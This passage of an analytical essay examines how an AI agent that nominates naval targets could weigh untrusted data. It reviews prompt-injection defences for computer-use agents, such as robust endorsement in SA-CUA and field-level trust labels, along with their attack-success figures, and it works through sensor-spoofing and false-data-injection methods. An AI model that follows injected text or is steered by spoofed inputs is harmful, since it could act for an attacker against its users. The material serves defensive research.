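| Position and speed | Normally the ship's GPS receiver | The crew, or anyone who deceives the receiver |
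| Destination and arrival time | The crew's typing | The crew |
| Time of reception | The navy's clock | Anyone who deceives that clock |

No single trust label suits the whole record, because it contains both the navy's own clock reading and the crew's promise to arrive at noon. Labeling it all "untrusted" removes the distinction between the two, while labeling it all "trusted" leads the agent to trust the promise as much as the clock reading.

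*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) demonstrates the problem with an office agent. A tool returns a contact record whose name field is trusted but whose email address came from an outside attacker. A simpler check let the agent email the attacker because the address had appeared in an earlier tool result. Chinaei's system, ARM, blocked the message because it assigns each field its own trust level. This was one constructed scenario, so it shows that field-level labels can matter, but not how often they do.

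ARM also has a default that a targeting system should avoid. A field without its own label inherits the label of the whole record, so if an engineer forgets to mark the arrival time as crew-supplied, ARM trusts it as much as the rest of the record. Chinaei gives a signed tool response as an example of trusted data, and ARM's standard threshold lets trusted tool data through, so false data in a tanker's signed message could reach `nominate`. Treating every unlabeled field as untrusted would be safer.

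The separate histories also have to be preserved when data passes through the quarantined model. In line 3 of the maritime plan, the model fills in all three fields itself, so their labels merge. Engineers could instead let the model choose only the track number and have ordinary software copy the coordinates from that track. The choice of track would still depend on all the data, but the record would show which radar measured the coordinates and when. AuthorityFlow needs this information to apply its table of which source may settle which fact.

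### Authentic messages from the enemy

Most authentication is designed on the assumption that the genuine sender is on the receiver's side. When a message is intercepted from an enemy, the genuine sender is the enemy. If the navy could prove that the minelayer's captain wrote the message about sailing at noon, it would prove that an enemy controlled every word.

Software that trusts every verified message would then label the captain's words the same as the commander's orders. A label that lists everyone who could have written a value works better, because verification puts the captain's name on the list and keeps it there.

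Intercepts are still valuable, because people often write the truth to their own side. Their reliability depends on whether the sender expected the enemy to be listening, as the garrison at Midway expected Japan to be. Codebreakers may have other ways to judge this, but the signature contains no information about it.

### What authentication forces an enemy to do

Authentication is useful even against a capable enemy. Without it, anyone with a transmitter can report ships that don't exist, and faking a thousand costs little more than faking one. With secure digital signatures, the enemy needs stolen keys, a dishonest registry or real objects in the water. Each decoy then requires a real boat, which the enemy has to put where the navy is looking and where other sensors may notice it. A signed false report also shows which key signed it, so the navy can reject that key from then on.

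Car theft offers a civilian precedent. Anderson credits electronic immobilisers, which prevent the engine from starting unless the key sends a correct reply, with making cars harder to steal. Keyless entry then let thieves relay the signal from a key inside the owner's house to the car outside, so the car accepted a genuine key that was in the wrong place. Vehicle thefts in Britain rose by 56% in 2017. The thieves did have to come to the house, consistent with the argument for authentication, but doing so took little effort. A decoy may also take little effort if it only has to fool a camera for one pass of a drone.

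Enemies may also look for a way around the signed channel. When European banks moved to chip cards, fraud against those cards rose for several years because criminals used copies in American cash machines that still read the magnetic strip. A targeting agent has the same weakness if it switches to unsigned broadcasts whenever signed data stops arriving, because an enemy could get around authentication by jamming the signed channel. To keep the benefit of authentication, the agent would have to stop nominating targets during the jamming, or send an officer the unsigned position and state clearly that the signed source had failed.

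## When an untrusted value may be treated as trusted

A valid signature can show that a position came from the navy's own radar. A strict policy would still block the target nomination until the program endorsed the position, which means relabelling it as trusted. Endorsement can take one line of code because it changes only the label, but deciding which values deserve the new label is much harder.

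### Conditions for relabelling a value

David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) gave an early rule for admitting outside data, drawing on how businesses protect their accounts. In their model, only certified programs may change protected data. If such a program takes in outside data, such as figures typed by a clerk, it must turn every possible input, including any an enemy might choose, into valid protected data or reject it. But the people who certify the program decide what counts as valid. If they accept any latitude between −90 and 90 degrees, the program can admit a false position without breaking the rule.

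*Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) describes a small programming language with an endorsement command, `endorse(e, ℓ)`, which returns the value of *e* unchanged but with the higher integrity label ℓ. A programmer who uses it accepts that untrusted code may have affected the value, and asserts that "the real security policy is insensitive to the value". In the paper's example, an untrusted customer chooses which item to buy from a business that sells information, and the seller doesn't mind which, as long as the customer pays.

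To work out what security is left after an endorsement, Myers and colleagues analyse the program as if the command could return any value at all:

endorse(*e*, ℓ) → any value.

After a value is endorsed, the program's remaining guarantee must hold whatever that value is. This is a demanding requirement for a strike, because endorsing `pick.coords` directly would mean that the commander would accept the weapon landing anywhere. Something must first narrow the possible coordinates to those the commander would accept.

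The theory also concerns who controls the relabelling. In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers studied the mirror-image problem, the deliberate release of secrets. They called a release *robust* if an attacker can affect neither what the program releases nor whether it releases anything. For instance, a program might publish *z* only if *x* is true. The release is robust if the attacker can change neither *x* nor *z*.

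Under a related condition from Myers and colleagues, an endorsed value takes on the label of the decision to endorse it, as well as its new label. A position would therefore stay untrusted if a watch agent endorsed it only because an intercepted message sounded urgent.

### A check that the value cannot influence

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* applies this principle to AI agents as *robust endorsement*, in which a value can pass or fail a check but cannot influence it. Suppose a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the quarantined model finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post. Asking a second language model whether this is the right package would not be robust, because that model would have to read the candidate name, and an attacker could write a "name" containing text that persuades the model to approve it.

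The robust procedure has three steps:

1. A component that never sees the candidate derives an expectation from trusted sources alone. The expectation may be one value, a finite set of values or a pattern.
2. Ordinary software compares the candidate with the expectation by a fixed rule, without asking a model for its judgment.
3. If they match, the software relabels the candidate as trusted and shows it to the planner. If they don't, the candidate stays untrusted.

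Let *t* be the trusted data, *c* the candidate, and E(*t*) the set of values that meet the expectation. The result is

*c* if *c* ∈ E(*t*), and a rejection otherwise.

An enemy who controls *c* completely can therefore choose among at most |E(*t*)| + 1 outcomes. If E(*t*) has one member, the enemy can only decide whether the agent gets the right value or no value. This guarantee is weaker than the one Zdancewic and Myers required of a robust release, because the enemy can still affect whether the endorsement happens.

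If a trusted component can already work out the right answer, the agent would often do better to use that answer directly than to read the untrusted one. When SA-CUA, the system that the paper describes, endorses a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), its software rebuilds the command from the checked parts and discards the text it read. The untrusted candidate is useful when trusted sources can determine which values would be acceptable but not which of them the task needs. E(*t*) then has several members, so the enemy can also choose among them.

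### How SA-CUA endorses values

SA-CUA operates ordinary programs by mouse and keyboard. Before the planner sees the screen, software blacks out everything it doesn't recognise as trusted. The quarantined model sees the whole screen and may answer only with a value of a requested type, such as a web address or a date. The planner gets this answer as a hidden variable. It can report the variable to the user without endorsing it, but must endorse it before reading it or using it in a consequential action.

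The planner picks an endorsement route according to where a trusted expectation can come from. These are the main ones:

| Source of the expectation | What the software accepts |
|---|---|
| The user's request | A value that appears there as a complete term |
| The planner model's own knowledge | A match with the answer a model gives without seeing the screen |
| A short list that the planner writes | Any value on the list |
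| A registry with controlled entry | Any name in the registry |
| An official listing on an approved site | Any value in the listing |
| A fresh search of an approved site | A match with an answer found without the candidate |
| The user's contact book | A sender whose address matches exactly |
| A pattern | Any value of the right form, such as a version number |

Finding a program's name in the archive of the Ubuntu operating system is enough to trust the name, because only trusted maintainers can add programs there. SA-CUA does not consider a match on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, sufficient because anyone can register a name on it. An attacker who could choose the reference source could also defeat the comparison. To prevent this, SA-CUA takes its search terms from trusted text and requires the address of any listing to contain a term from the user's request.

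A pattern is the weakest expectation in the table. To check a Node.js version, SA-CUA combines the pattern with the official list of releases, but an attacker could still pass the check by picking an old release from that list.

### Seventy-eight substituted values

The researchers tested SA-CUA on 78 tasks in which the attacker's value had the same type as the correct one. Forty tasks asked the agent to install a text-editor plugin with help from a forum thread, where the top comment gave a malicious address and fake replies vouched for it. Twenty-eight used an email program, and many involved a sender whose address resembled a real contact's. The other ten concerned a shared software project, and in some of them two accounts displayed the name "Alice Kim" and differed only in username.

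The comparison system, CaMeL-CUA, is the screen-operating version of CaMeL, which writes its plan before it sees the screen.

| Agent | Successful attacks, Qwen3.8-27B | Tasks completed, Qwen3.8-27B | Successful attacks, GPT-5.6-Luna | Tasks completed, GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 43.6% | 53.4% | 38.5% | 60.3% |
| CaMeL-CUA | 0% | 18.8% | 0% | 29.5% |
| SA-CUA | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 69.2% |

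The Qwen tests ran each task three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA, which completed almost as many tasks as the unprotected agent. With GPT-5.6-Luna, SA-CUA completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, because an agent that adopts the attacker's value usually fails the user's task as well. But SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent and cost about four times as much after caching.

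The average combines three groups of tasks with very different results. With Qwen, SA-CUA completed 83% of the plugin tasks, 40% of the project tasks and 8% of the email tasks. The forty plugin tasks are variations on one problem, with the same forum thread and correct answer, and the plugin is well known enough for the model to recall its address from training. The email tasks are a better guide to a watch agent's work because the agent had to find particular senders and documents that no model could have learned about in advance.

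SA-CUA also relies on GitHub, which hosts the plugin and carries material written by outside users. The researchers accept that these users could in principle manipulate it, but they treat GitHub as an authority anyway because some tasks would otherwise be impossible. A navy makes the same concession when it labels its radar "trusted" because it has nothing better, but it faces a more determined opponent.

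According to the paper, some untrusted content cannot be independently checked. For example, a user might say "find me a laptop that [condition] and buy it" when only the seller's description shows whether the laptop meets the condition. In another task, the user wanted to send $100 to a grocer whose account number appeared only on an untrusted page. The unprotected agent made the payment, but SA-CUA could not because it had nothing to compare the number with. These gaps, and the controls that SA-CUA had blacked out, reduced its performance even without an attacker. With Qwen, it completed 50.5% of 99 ordinary web tasks, compared with 90.9% for the unprotected agent.

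### Values from a small set

A rival approach is to accept untrusted values without checking them, provided that they come from a small set. FIDES can do this because Costa and colleagues add a type to each integrity label. The types run from a yes or no, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string.

A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no, labelled (U, bool), and still refuse untrusted free text.

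In LLMbda's email example, the program restricts the quarantined model's answer to the short list of subject tags and then endorses it explicitly. FIDES can instead exempt small values automatically, though Costa and colleagues left this exemption off in their own evaluation. Garby and colleagues object that, with an automatic exemption, someone reviewing a particular run cannot tell an intended exception from a real leak. An explicit `endorse` command at least shows the reviewer where to check.

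The approach needs a way to measure influence, and Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Quantification of Integrity*, supply one. They suggest that a system might reasonably combine trusted and untrusted sensors if the untrusted ones cannot corrupt the result too much. They call such corruption *contamination*, and define it as the information that someone who sees the trusted inputs and outputs learns about the untrusted inputs. On average over many runs, it is

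C = I(U_in ; T_out | T_in),

where I is mutual information, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If a program combines an untrusted random bit with a trusted one so that the output reveals the untrusted bit, the contamination is one bit.

By this measure, an enemy who controls the choice among eight equally likely approved targets causes three bits of contamination. But if the choice is between a crewed vessel and an abandoned one, a single bit determines whether anyone is killed.

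The average can be even smaller without the harm shrinking to match. Suppose the approved list wrongly includes a ferry, and the enemy switches the nomination from the minelayer to the ferry in one run out of 100. The contamination is then

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits per run,

yet every switch can still lead to a strike on the ferry. The three-bit limit also applies to each run separately, so an enemy who can influence ten nominations may have up to 30 bits to use.

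A better test is the one Myers and colleagues apply to endorsement, which is whether the policy is insensitive to the value. A list of eight warships passes if the commander would strike them in any order, and so would a list of 800, but a list of two fails if one of them is a ferry. A list that passes can later fail, for example when a hospital ship anchors beside one of the approved targets.

In one experiment with SA-CUA, the researchers tested the small-set approach by removing the endorsement tools, letting the planner read the quarantined model's typed answers directly, and allowing clicks on hidden parts of the screen. In a single run with Qwen, attacks succeeded on 3.8% of the value-substitution tasks, compared with none for the full system. Most of SA-CUA's protection on these tasks therefore seems to come from hiding the attacker's text from the planner, and endorsement stopped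 the few remaining attacks.

This is more favorable to small sets than the argument about ferries suggests. However, the correct value was also available somewhere in all 78 tasks, so the quarantined model could often have found it despite the attack. It could not if the enemy's report were the only report available.

Unlike FIDES, SA-CUA refuses yes-or-no answers from the quarantined model, because software can hardly verify them. A bare "yes" contains nothing to compare with a contact book or a chart.

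### Endorsing a coordinate

Robust endorsement works about as well for a fixed target, such as the surveyed bridge, as it does for a colleague's email address, although the agent could simply use the trusted value instead.

The minelayer case is harder. Suppose the candidate is the position in the ship's broadcast, and the navy has decided to trust its coastal radar for positions. An engineer might write a check that accepts the broadcast position if the nearest radar contact is close to it. This check is not robust, although it looks independent, because the candidate determines which contact the software compares it with. If the crew broadcast a position 30 kilometres east of the ship and a ferry happens to be there, the software compares the position with the ferry's and the check passes.

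In a robust version of the check, a component that never reads the broadcast first calculates how far the minelayer could have sailed since its last confirmed radar position. After ten minutes at 20 knots, the ship could be anywhere within about 6 kilometres of that position, so the false position fails. If the radar lost the ship an hour ago, the radius is 37 kilometres and the false position passes.

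The check is therefore strictest when it is least needed, because an agent with a current radar position can nominate that position and ignore the broadcast one. Without a current radar position, the area where the ship is expected soon grows to cover much of the watch area. If the radar has never identified the ship, no component can predict its position, and the check can only test whether the broadcast position is inside the watch area.

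All of this assumes that the radar is correctly labeled as trusted. The procedure stops the broadcast from influencing the check, but an enemy who deceives the radar influences the expected value used in the check.

### Endorsing an identity

Contact books work for people who want others to recognise them, and some ship operators want the same for their ships. A navy knows its own vessels, and a ferry company has good reason to provide an accurate list of its fleet. The agent can use such lists to exclude vessels from consideration. This removes the ferries from E(*t*), so the enemy can no longer choose one by tampering with the tracks. The exclusion needs a secure link between each listed ship and its track, because if the agent relied on a radio name alone, the minelayer could use a ferry's name and be excluded too.

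The minelayer isn't in any contact book. The agent could check that the minelayer's track number is on the navy's current list of tracks, but this is like finding a package name on PyPI. The tracking system numbers whatever it detects, including decoys, so a listed number doesn't show what the object is.

A reference library of enemy ships offers a better expectation. A component that reads only the commander's order and the library might find that the enemy's minelayers are 65 to 70 metres long. Software then compares this range with the length of the ship in the drone's picture. The expectation rests on facts that the enemy cannot change at short notice, and the picture does not affect it. But it describes a class of ship, so the dredger from the earlier example would also pass if it were 68 metres long.

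The commander's criterion also includes what the ship is doing. A minelayer on its way to be scrapped may not be a target, while a fishing boat that is dropping mines may be. No library records what a ship is doing now, so the agent has to learn it from observation, which the enemy can influence.

### Endorsing a schedule

Facts outside the enemy's control limit when some events can happen. Suppose the minelayer sits so deep in the water that it can leave harbour only within two hours of high tide. A component with a tide table can list tomorrow's possible departure times without reading any intercepts. On a coast with two high tides a day, those times cover about eight hours out of 24, and the software can reject an intercepted departure time outside them.

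If noon is within those hours, the captain's message about sailing at noon passes, whether or not the captain means it. The tide table shows only when the ship could sail. The captain's intention, like the grocer's account number, is available only from the untrusted source.

The agent doesn't have to discard the message. SA-CUA lets its planner report an unendorsed value to the user as long as no consequential action depends on it. A watch agent could likewise tell an officer that an intercept mentions noon and that no independent evidence supports the time. The agent may also send a drone only if the commander doesn't count a drone flight as consequential.

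### Denial by failed checks

An enemy who cannot get a false value through a robust check can still try to make a true value fail it. In office work this usually does little harm, because the user can still do the job by hand. With Qwen, 49.1% of SA-CUA's runs on the value-substitution tasks reached neither the user's goal nor the attacker's, and the paper describes these failures as harmless. Failures in targeting can do more harm, because a minelayer whose nomination as a target fails continues laying mines.

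Clarkson and Schneider treat this loss as a separate form of damage, which they call *suppression* and measure by how much information about the correct output goes missing. Either kind of damage can occur without the other. If a program outputs the correct value alongside an untrusted one, the output is contaminated but nothing is suppressed. Random noise that scrambles the correct value suppresses it even when there is no attacker.

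Suppose the minelayer is equally likely to be any of eight tracks, so a correct nomination carries three bits of information. The enemy can destroy all three bits by making the check fail every time. Yet the enemy had at most one bit of influence, over whether the check passed or failed, and never got a false target accepted, so a designer who measured only contamination would consider this a success.

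Getting the wrong ship struck is also harder than protecting the minelayer. If the agent must endorse the coordinates, the identity and the time before it nominates a ship, the enemy has to get all three past their checks for the first attack, but needs only one check to fail for the second. A disguise that changes the ship's apparent length would make a check fail, as would a second broadcast position like the *Pirop*'s, if the agent rejects ships with conflicting reports.

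Strict checks reject some true targets even when nobody interferes. If each of the three checks wrongly rejects 10% of genuine values, and these errors are independent, only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of correct nominations pass. Wider tolerances would let more of them through, but also more false values. The commander may well prefer to lose correct nominations when a strike is near a ferry route, but the choice is less obvious when a minefield is about to close a harbour.

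In the maritime plan, a failed check might also produce the same empty form as a search that found no matching track. The commander could not then tell whether the sea was empty or a minelayer had caused the check to fail. The agent should therefore record which value failed and what the software expected, and send both to an officer.

A failed check can also prompt another attempt. In many of SA-CUA's successful runs, the first endorsement attempt failed and a better-aimed second one succeeded. A watch agent whose identity check failed could send a drone back for a picture from another angle. Kim and colleagues' FLOWSH instead holds back a command's changes to files until the user approves or rejects them. Both responses keep a true target from disappearing unnoticed, but the enemy can exploit both. If every failed check sends out a drone, a few fishing boats with inconsistent broadcasts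 could keep the drones busy while the minelayer works elsewhere.

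## When agreement between sensors is evidence

A robust check compares a value with an expectation that the enemy cannot influence. For a ship at sea, that expectation usually has to come from another sensor. If the coastal radar and the drone's camera put the minelayer in the same place, the agent has better grounds for nominating it than if only one does. How much better depends on what the enemy would have to do to make both sensors wrong. *Corroboration* is support for a value from sources that the enemy would have to deceive separately.

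### What makes two sources independent

Suppose the maritime agent gets three reports of a ship's position, from a coastal radio receiver, a commercial satellite service and an allied navy's map. If all three trace back to the ship's own AIS broadcast, the agent has only one source, and the crew can falsify all three reports with one false transmission.

Independence also depends on which value the agent is checking. The table shows what an enemy would have to do to falsify each of two kinds of value.

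| Report | To falsify the position | To falsify the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal radar | Create a false echo | Imitate the size of the ship's echo |
| Drone picture | Deceive the drone's satellite navigation | Disguise a ship or build a mock-up |
| Ship's broadcast | Transmit a false position | Transmit a false name |
| Allied map built from broadcasts | Nothing further | Nothing further |

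The radar and the drone provide independent evidence of an object's position, because a false radar echo doesn't affect the drone's navigation. Their evidence of its identity is much less independent, because one mock-up of the right size and shape can produce a false identification from both.

A simple formula shows how much a shared weakness matters. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy deceives any one sensor separately, and *s* the chance that a single act deceives all of them. The chance that all *n* sensors are wrong together is

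P(all *n* wrong) = *s* + (1 − *s*) · *pⁿ*.

Here *p* is the chance that a sensor is wrong independently of the others, and *s* is the chance that a single act deceives them all. If *p* is 5% and *s* is zero, two sensors are wrong together 0.25% of the time. If *s* is also 5%, two sensors are wrong together 5.2% of the time, and ten sensors 5% of the time, because adding sensors reduces only the chance that independent errors coincide. An enemy will look for an act that deceives every sensor, so the rate of shared failures in peacetime is a poor guide to *s* in a war.

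### Marzullo's interval method

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives a method for combining sensors that disagree in industrial control programs, such as one that reads several thermometers in a chemical vessel. Each sensor reports an interval instead of a single number, and a correct sensor's interval always contains the true value. If at most *f* of the *n* sensors are wrong, at least *n* − *f* intervals must contain the true value. The program therefore keeps the range from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least *n* − *f* intervals.

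Suppose three sensors measure how many kilometres a ship is east of a lighthouse. The radar reports [10, 12], the drone [11, 13] and the ship's broadcast [30, 31]. With *n* = 3 and *f* = 1, the software looks for a region that at least two intervals cover, and the only one is [11, 12]. The broadcast interval doesn't overlap this region, so the software can also flag it as wrong.

Suppose the enemy has also deceived the drone's navigation, and the drone reports [30, 32]. Two intervals cover [30, 31], so the software accepts that as the ship's position and flags the radar, the only correct sensor, as faulty. If the engineers had set *f* to 2, the software would keep any value that even one interval covers. The result would be [10, 32], which contains the ship but is 22 kilometres wide.

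The two false sensors succeed only because they agree. If the drone had reported [50, 51], no two intervals would overlap, and the software could infer from the empty result that more than one sensor was wrong.

*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) used a computer proof system to show that Marzullo's fused interval always contains the true value if no more than *f* sensors are faulty. Someone has to assume a value for *f*. Marzullo's method also calls for sensors that "fail independently", which is reasonable for thermometers that wear out, but an enemy tries to make sensors fail together.

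Duplicate feeds make this worse. Suppose the agent receives accurate radar and drone reports and three copies of the false broadcast. The engineers count five sensors and set *f* to 2. The three copies cover [30, 31], while only two intervals cover [11, 12], so the method returns the false position. If the engineers group the copies as one source, then *n* = 3 and *f* = 1, and the method gives the right answer. So *n* should count only sources that the enemy must deceive separately.

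The share of wrong sensors also affects how precise the result is. Marzullo proved that if fewer than half the sensors are wrong, the result is no wider than some sensor's interval, though that sensor may itself be wrong. If fewer than a third are wrong, the result is no wider than some correct sensor's interval. Tolerating one sensor that may report an absurdly wide interval therefore takes at least four sensors.

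A false sensor can still do harm within these limits. For example, with *f* = 1, four sensors that report [10, 14], [11, 20], [12, 18] and [18.1, 20.1] give the result [12, 14]. If the enemy moves the last report 100 metres west, it touches the third, and the result jumps to [12, 18]. Rushby describes this kind of jump and recommends a later rule by Schmid and Schossmaier, which removes the jump but gives up some precision. Their rule gives [12, 18] in both cases.

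An agent that receives an interval must also decide how to act on it. Marzullo distinguishes actions that require every value in the interval to meet a condition from actions that a single value is enough to trigger. A plant should add a catalyst only if every pressure in the interval is high enough, but should open the relief valve if any pressure in it is too high. For a strike, a cautious rule would require every possible position to be inside the commander's area, and would stop the nomination if any were too close to a ferry.

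### How many false sensors an estimate can survive

Marzullo's sensors all measure the same quantity. Real sensors often measure different things, such as direction, distance or speed, and a model of the ship's motion relates these measurements. Researchers in *secure state estimation* study how many sensors can give false readings before software can no longer work out the true state.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows when software can recover the state of a linear system even though an attacker controls some of its sensors. The state *x* becomes A*x* at the next step, and the sensors report C*x* + *e*. The error *e* can take any value for a sensor that the attacker controls and is zero for the others. Software can recover the state when the attacker controls up to *q* sensors if and only if any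 two different states would produce different readings in more than 2*q* sensors.

The number is 2*q* because an attacker can exploit a difference that shows up in fewer sensors. Suppose two possible states differ only in the readings of two sensors. The attacker falsifies one reading to match the wrong state, while the other still matches the right one. One sensor then supports each state, and the software has no way to choose between them.

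A small example has three sensors that measure *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*. The true values are 10 and 20, so honest readings would be 10, 20 and 30. The attacker changes the second reading to 25. The software can tell that something is wrong, because 10 + 25 is not 30, but it has three equally good explanations:

- The state is (10, 20) and the *y* sensor is false.
- The state is (5, 25) and the *x* sensor is false.
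- The state is (10, 25) and the *x* + *y* sensor is false.

A fourth sensor that measures *x* − *y* would read −10, which fits only the first explanation unless a second sensor is also false.

Detecting false sensors takes less redundancy than correcting for them. According to *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025), software can detect up to *k* false sensors only if it can work out the system's state after losing any *k* sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada proved in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) that correcting for *s* false sensors requires the software to work out the state after losing any 2*s*. Correction is therefore impossible when half the sensors are false, because 2*s* is then all of them. The best possible figure below that limit is one false sensor out of three, or two out of five. Fawzi and colleagues also showed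 that almost all linear systems can reach it if the software uses readings from several moments.

These theorems rest on conditions that a naval agent would not fully meet:

- **A known linear model.** The software must know how the state changes. The minelayer's captain can turn or slow down at any time, so a false drift may look like a real manoeuvre.
- **No noise.** *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that the condition for exact recovery assumes perfect sensors and a perfect model. With noise, an attacker can hide a small error among the ordinary ones.
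- **A fixed set of false sensors.** The theorems assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) defends this as realistic because taking over a sensor takes time. But a transmitter that deceives one drone this minute might deceive another the next.

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that can recover the state with half or more of the sensors corrupted, "as long as proper conditions are satisfied". This is compatible with the older theorem, whose limit applies to recovery that is guaranteed against every possible attack. If two of four sensors are corrupted and contradict each other, the uncorrupted pair may be identifiable, but a competent enemy would make the corrupted pair agree.

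A system can also fail suddenly as it nears the limit. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns mobile phone networks, connects the same theory to safety monitors and finds that a safety guarantee can fail all at once even when the corresponding estimate degrades gradually. Similarly, Marzullo's method located the ship to within a kilometre with one false sensor, but with two its estimate was about 19 kilometres off and just as precise.

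### False readings that fit the honest ones

An attacker doesn't always have to falsify most of the sensors to pass a consistency check. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that false data can pass such a check perfectly even when the attacker leaves some of the meters untouched.

A grid's control centre estimates the state *x* from meter readings *z* = H*x* + *e*, where the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state and *e* is ordinary measurement error. The best-fitting estimate is

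x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW*z*,

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The software then calculates the *residual*, ‖*z* − Hx̂‖, which measures how far the readings are from what the estimate predicts. A large residual triggers an alarm.

Suppose the attacker picks an error *c* to introduce into the estimate, and adds *a* = H*c* to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(*z* + H*c*) = x̂ + *c*,

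and the difference between the readings and the prediction is

(*z* + H*c*) − H(x̂ + *c*) = *z* − Hx̂.

The attacked readings fit exactly as well as the genuine ones, so the residual is unchanged and lowering the alarm threshold would not help.

In the three-sensor example, an attacker who wants to raise *y* by 5 chooses *c* = (0, 5). The sensors measure *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, so H*c* = (0, 5, 5):

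| Sensor | Honest reading | Added | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| *y* | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| *x* + *y* | 30 | 5 | 35 |

The reported values are consistent, since 10 + 25 = 35, but the estimate of *y* is wrong by 5. The *x* sensor has not been compromised, and its reading is correct. That reading is consistent with the false state because the sensor never measured the part that the attacker changed.

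With *m* meters and *n* unknowns, Liu and colleagues proved that control of any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is always enough for such an attack. The formula gives two in the example, but an attacker who chooses the meters well can need far fewer than it gives. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually set one chosen estimate by falsifying ten meters. Four were enough for the easiest attack that introduced some error. The attacker must know H and reach the right meters before the control centre uses their readings. The study used a simplified linear model of the grid.

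The same thing can happen at sea. A direction-finding station measures the direction of a radio signal but not the distance to its source. If the minelayer's crew broadcast a false position 20 kilometres farther out along the same line, an uncompromised station's measurement will still match it. Radar, similarly, doesn't measure identity. When a tanker broadcasts a fishing boat's name with its own true position, the radar echo matches the broadcast position. An agent that counted this match as support for the whole message would treat the name as confirmed.

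Sensors that measure the full position leave less room for this. If the radar, the drone and a satellite each measure both coordinates, the enemy must shift all three readings by the same amount to keep them consistent. Engineers in other fields add a secret signal to the machine's controls and look for its effect in the readings. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* points out that this works only if the monitor can act on the system as well as observe it. The navy can't use this method here because it doesn't steer the minelayer.

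### Matching reports to one ship

Before software can check whether two reports agree, it has to decide that they describe the same ship, a step called *track correlation*. A common method predicts each track's position and attaches a new report to the track if the report is close enough to that position.

Matching sensor reports by position partly guarantees that the matched reports will agree. If a broadcast position is close to a radar echo, the software joins them into one track, which then shows two sensors in agreement. If the broadcast position is far from every echo, the software starts a new track instead of recording a conflict. To judge how much evidence a match provides, engineers have to ask how often a false position would also have matched an echo.

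Suppose the software accepts any match within one kilometre, and 50 ships are scattered at random over the 100-by-100-kilometre watch area. A false position chosen at random would fall within a kilometre of a ship about 1.6% of the time. If the same 50 ships were in a 10-by-10-kilometre harbour approach, the chance would be about 79%. If a true position finds its match 95% of the time, a match in open water is about 60 times as likely for a true position as for a false one, but in the harbour approach it is only 1.2 times as likely.

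These figures apply to random errors. An enemy can look up a ferry's position and broadcast it, so the match succeeds every time. Keeping up the match for an hour is harder, because the false broadcast has to copy each change of speed and course. A match that lasts through several turns is therefore better evidence than one at a single moment. It still doesn't confirm the ship's name, because a crew that reports its true movements under another ship's name will match the radar indefinitely.

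Motion limits help when comparing reports from different times. Marzullo's method widens an old reading by the most it could have changed since, much as the robust check on the minelayer's broadcast position did. The widened reading soon fits so many false positions that agreement with it is weak evidence.

A shared upstream source is harder to notice because software often hides it. An allied navy may combine a ship's broadcast with its own data and pass on only the resulting track. If the agent's system sends its tracks back to the ally, the same report can return later and look like confirmation. Counting the same report more than once also makes the combined position look more precise than it is. Averaging three independent measurements, each with a typical error of 300 metres, reduces the error to about 173 metres, but averaging three copies of one measurement leaves it at 300. Many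 of the 179 data sources that fed one version of Maven in 2024 may rely on the same satellites or broadcasts, so the total doesn't measure corroboration. Software could find the duplicates if each report kept a record of its origin through every transfer.

The drone's picture in line 4 of the maritime plan depends on the earlier track in a different way, because the track determines where the drone goes. In a busy shipping lane, the drone will probably find a ship there whether or not the track was right. The picture confirms the track only if it shows something unlikely at a random spot in the lane, such as mines on the ship's deck.

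Claims about schedules have the fewest separate sources. If three intercepted messages from the minelayer's crew all say that the ship will sail at noon, each sailor may be repeating what the captain said, so the captain could mislead the navy by misleading the crew. A picture of the ship taking on mines and fuel would be separate evidence, since the enemy would have to stage the loading to fake it, but it would support only the claim that the ship will sail soon, not that it will sail at noon.

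### RAND's finding on combined sensors

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known military study of this subject, concludes that combining different types of sensor can reduce the risk from adversarial attacks. It uses this term for inputs designed to make an AI model misclassify them. The RAND report, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, dates from October 2022 or later.

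In the report's scenario, American forces search for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications, and the enemy tries to hide it. The researchers tested each type of sensor separately:

- **Cameras.** They put printed patterns on and around a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. In digital tests the patterns had cut detection almost to zero, but in the field they stopped working above about 100 feet. To work from realistic distances, a pattern might have to be the size of a football field.
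- **Imaging radar.** In a simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles reduced a model's detection score from 57% to 32%. Retraining the model on such images brought it back to 56%.
- **Intercepted speech.** A sophisticated attack on a model that identifies speakers reduced its accuracy from 82% to 70%. Simply lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%.

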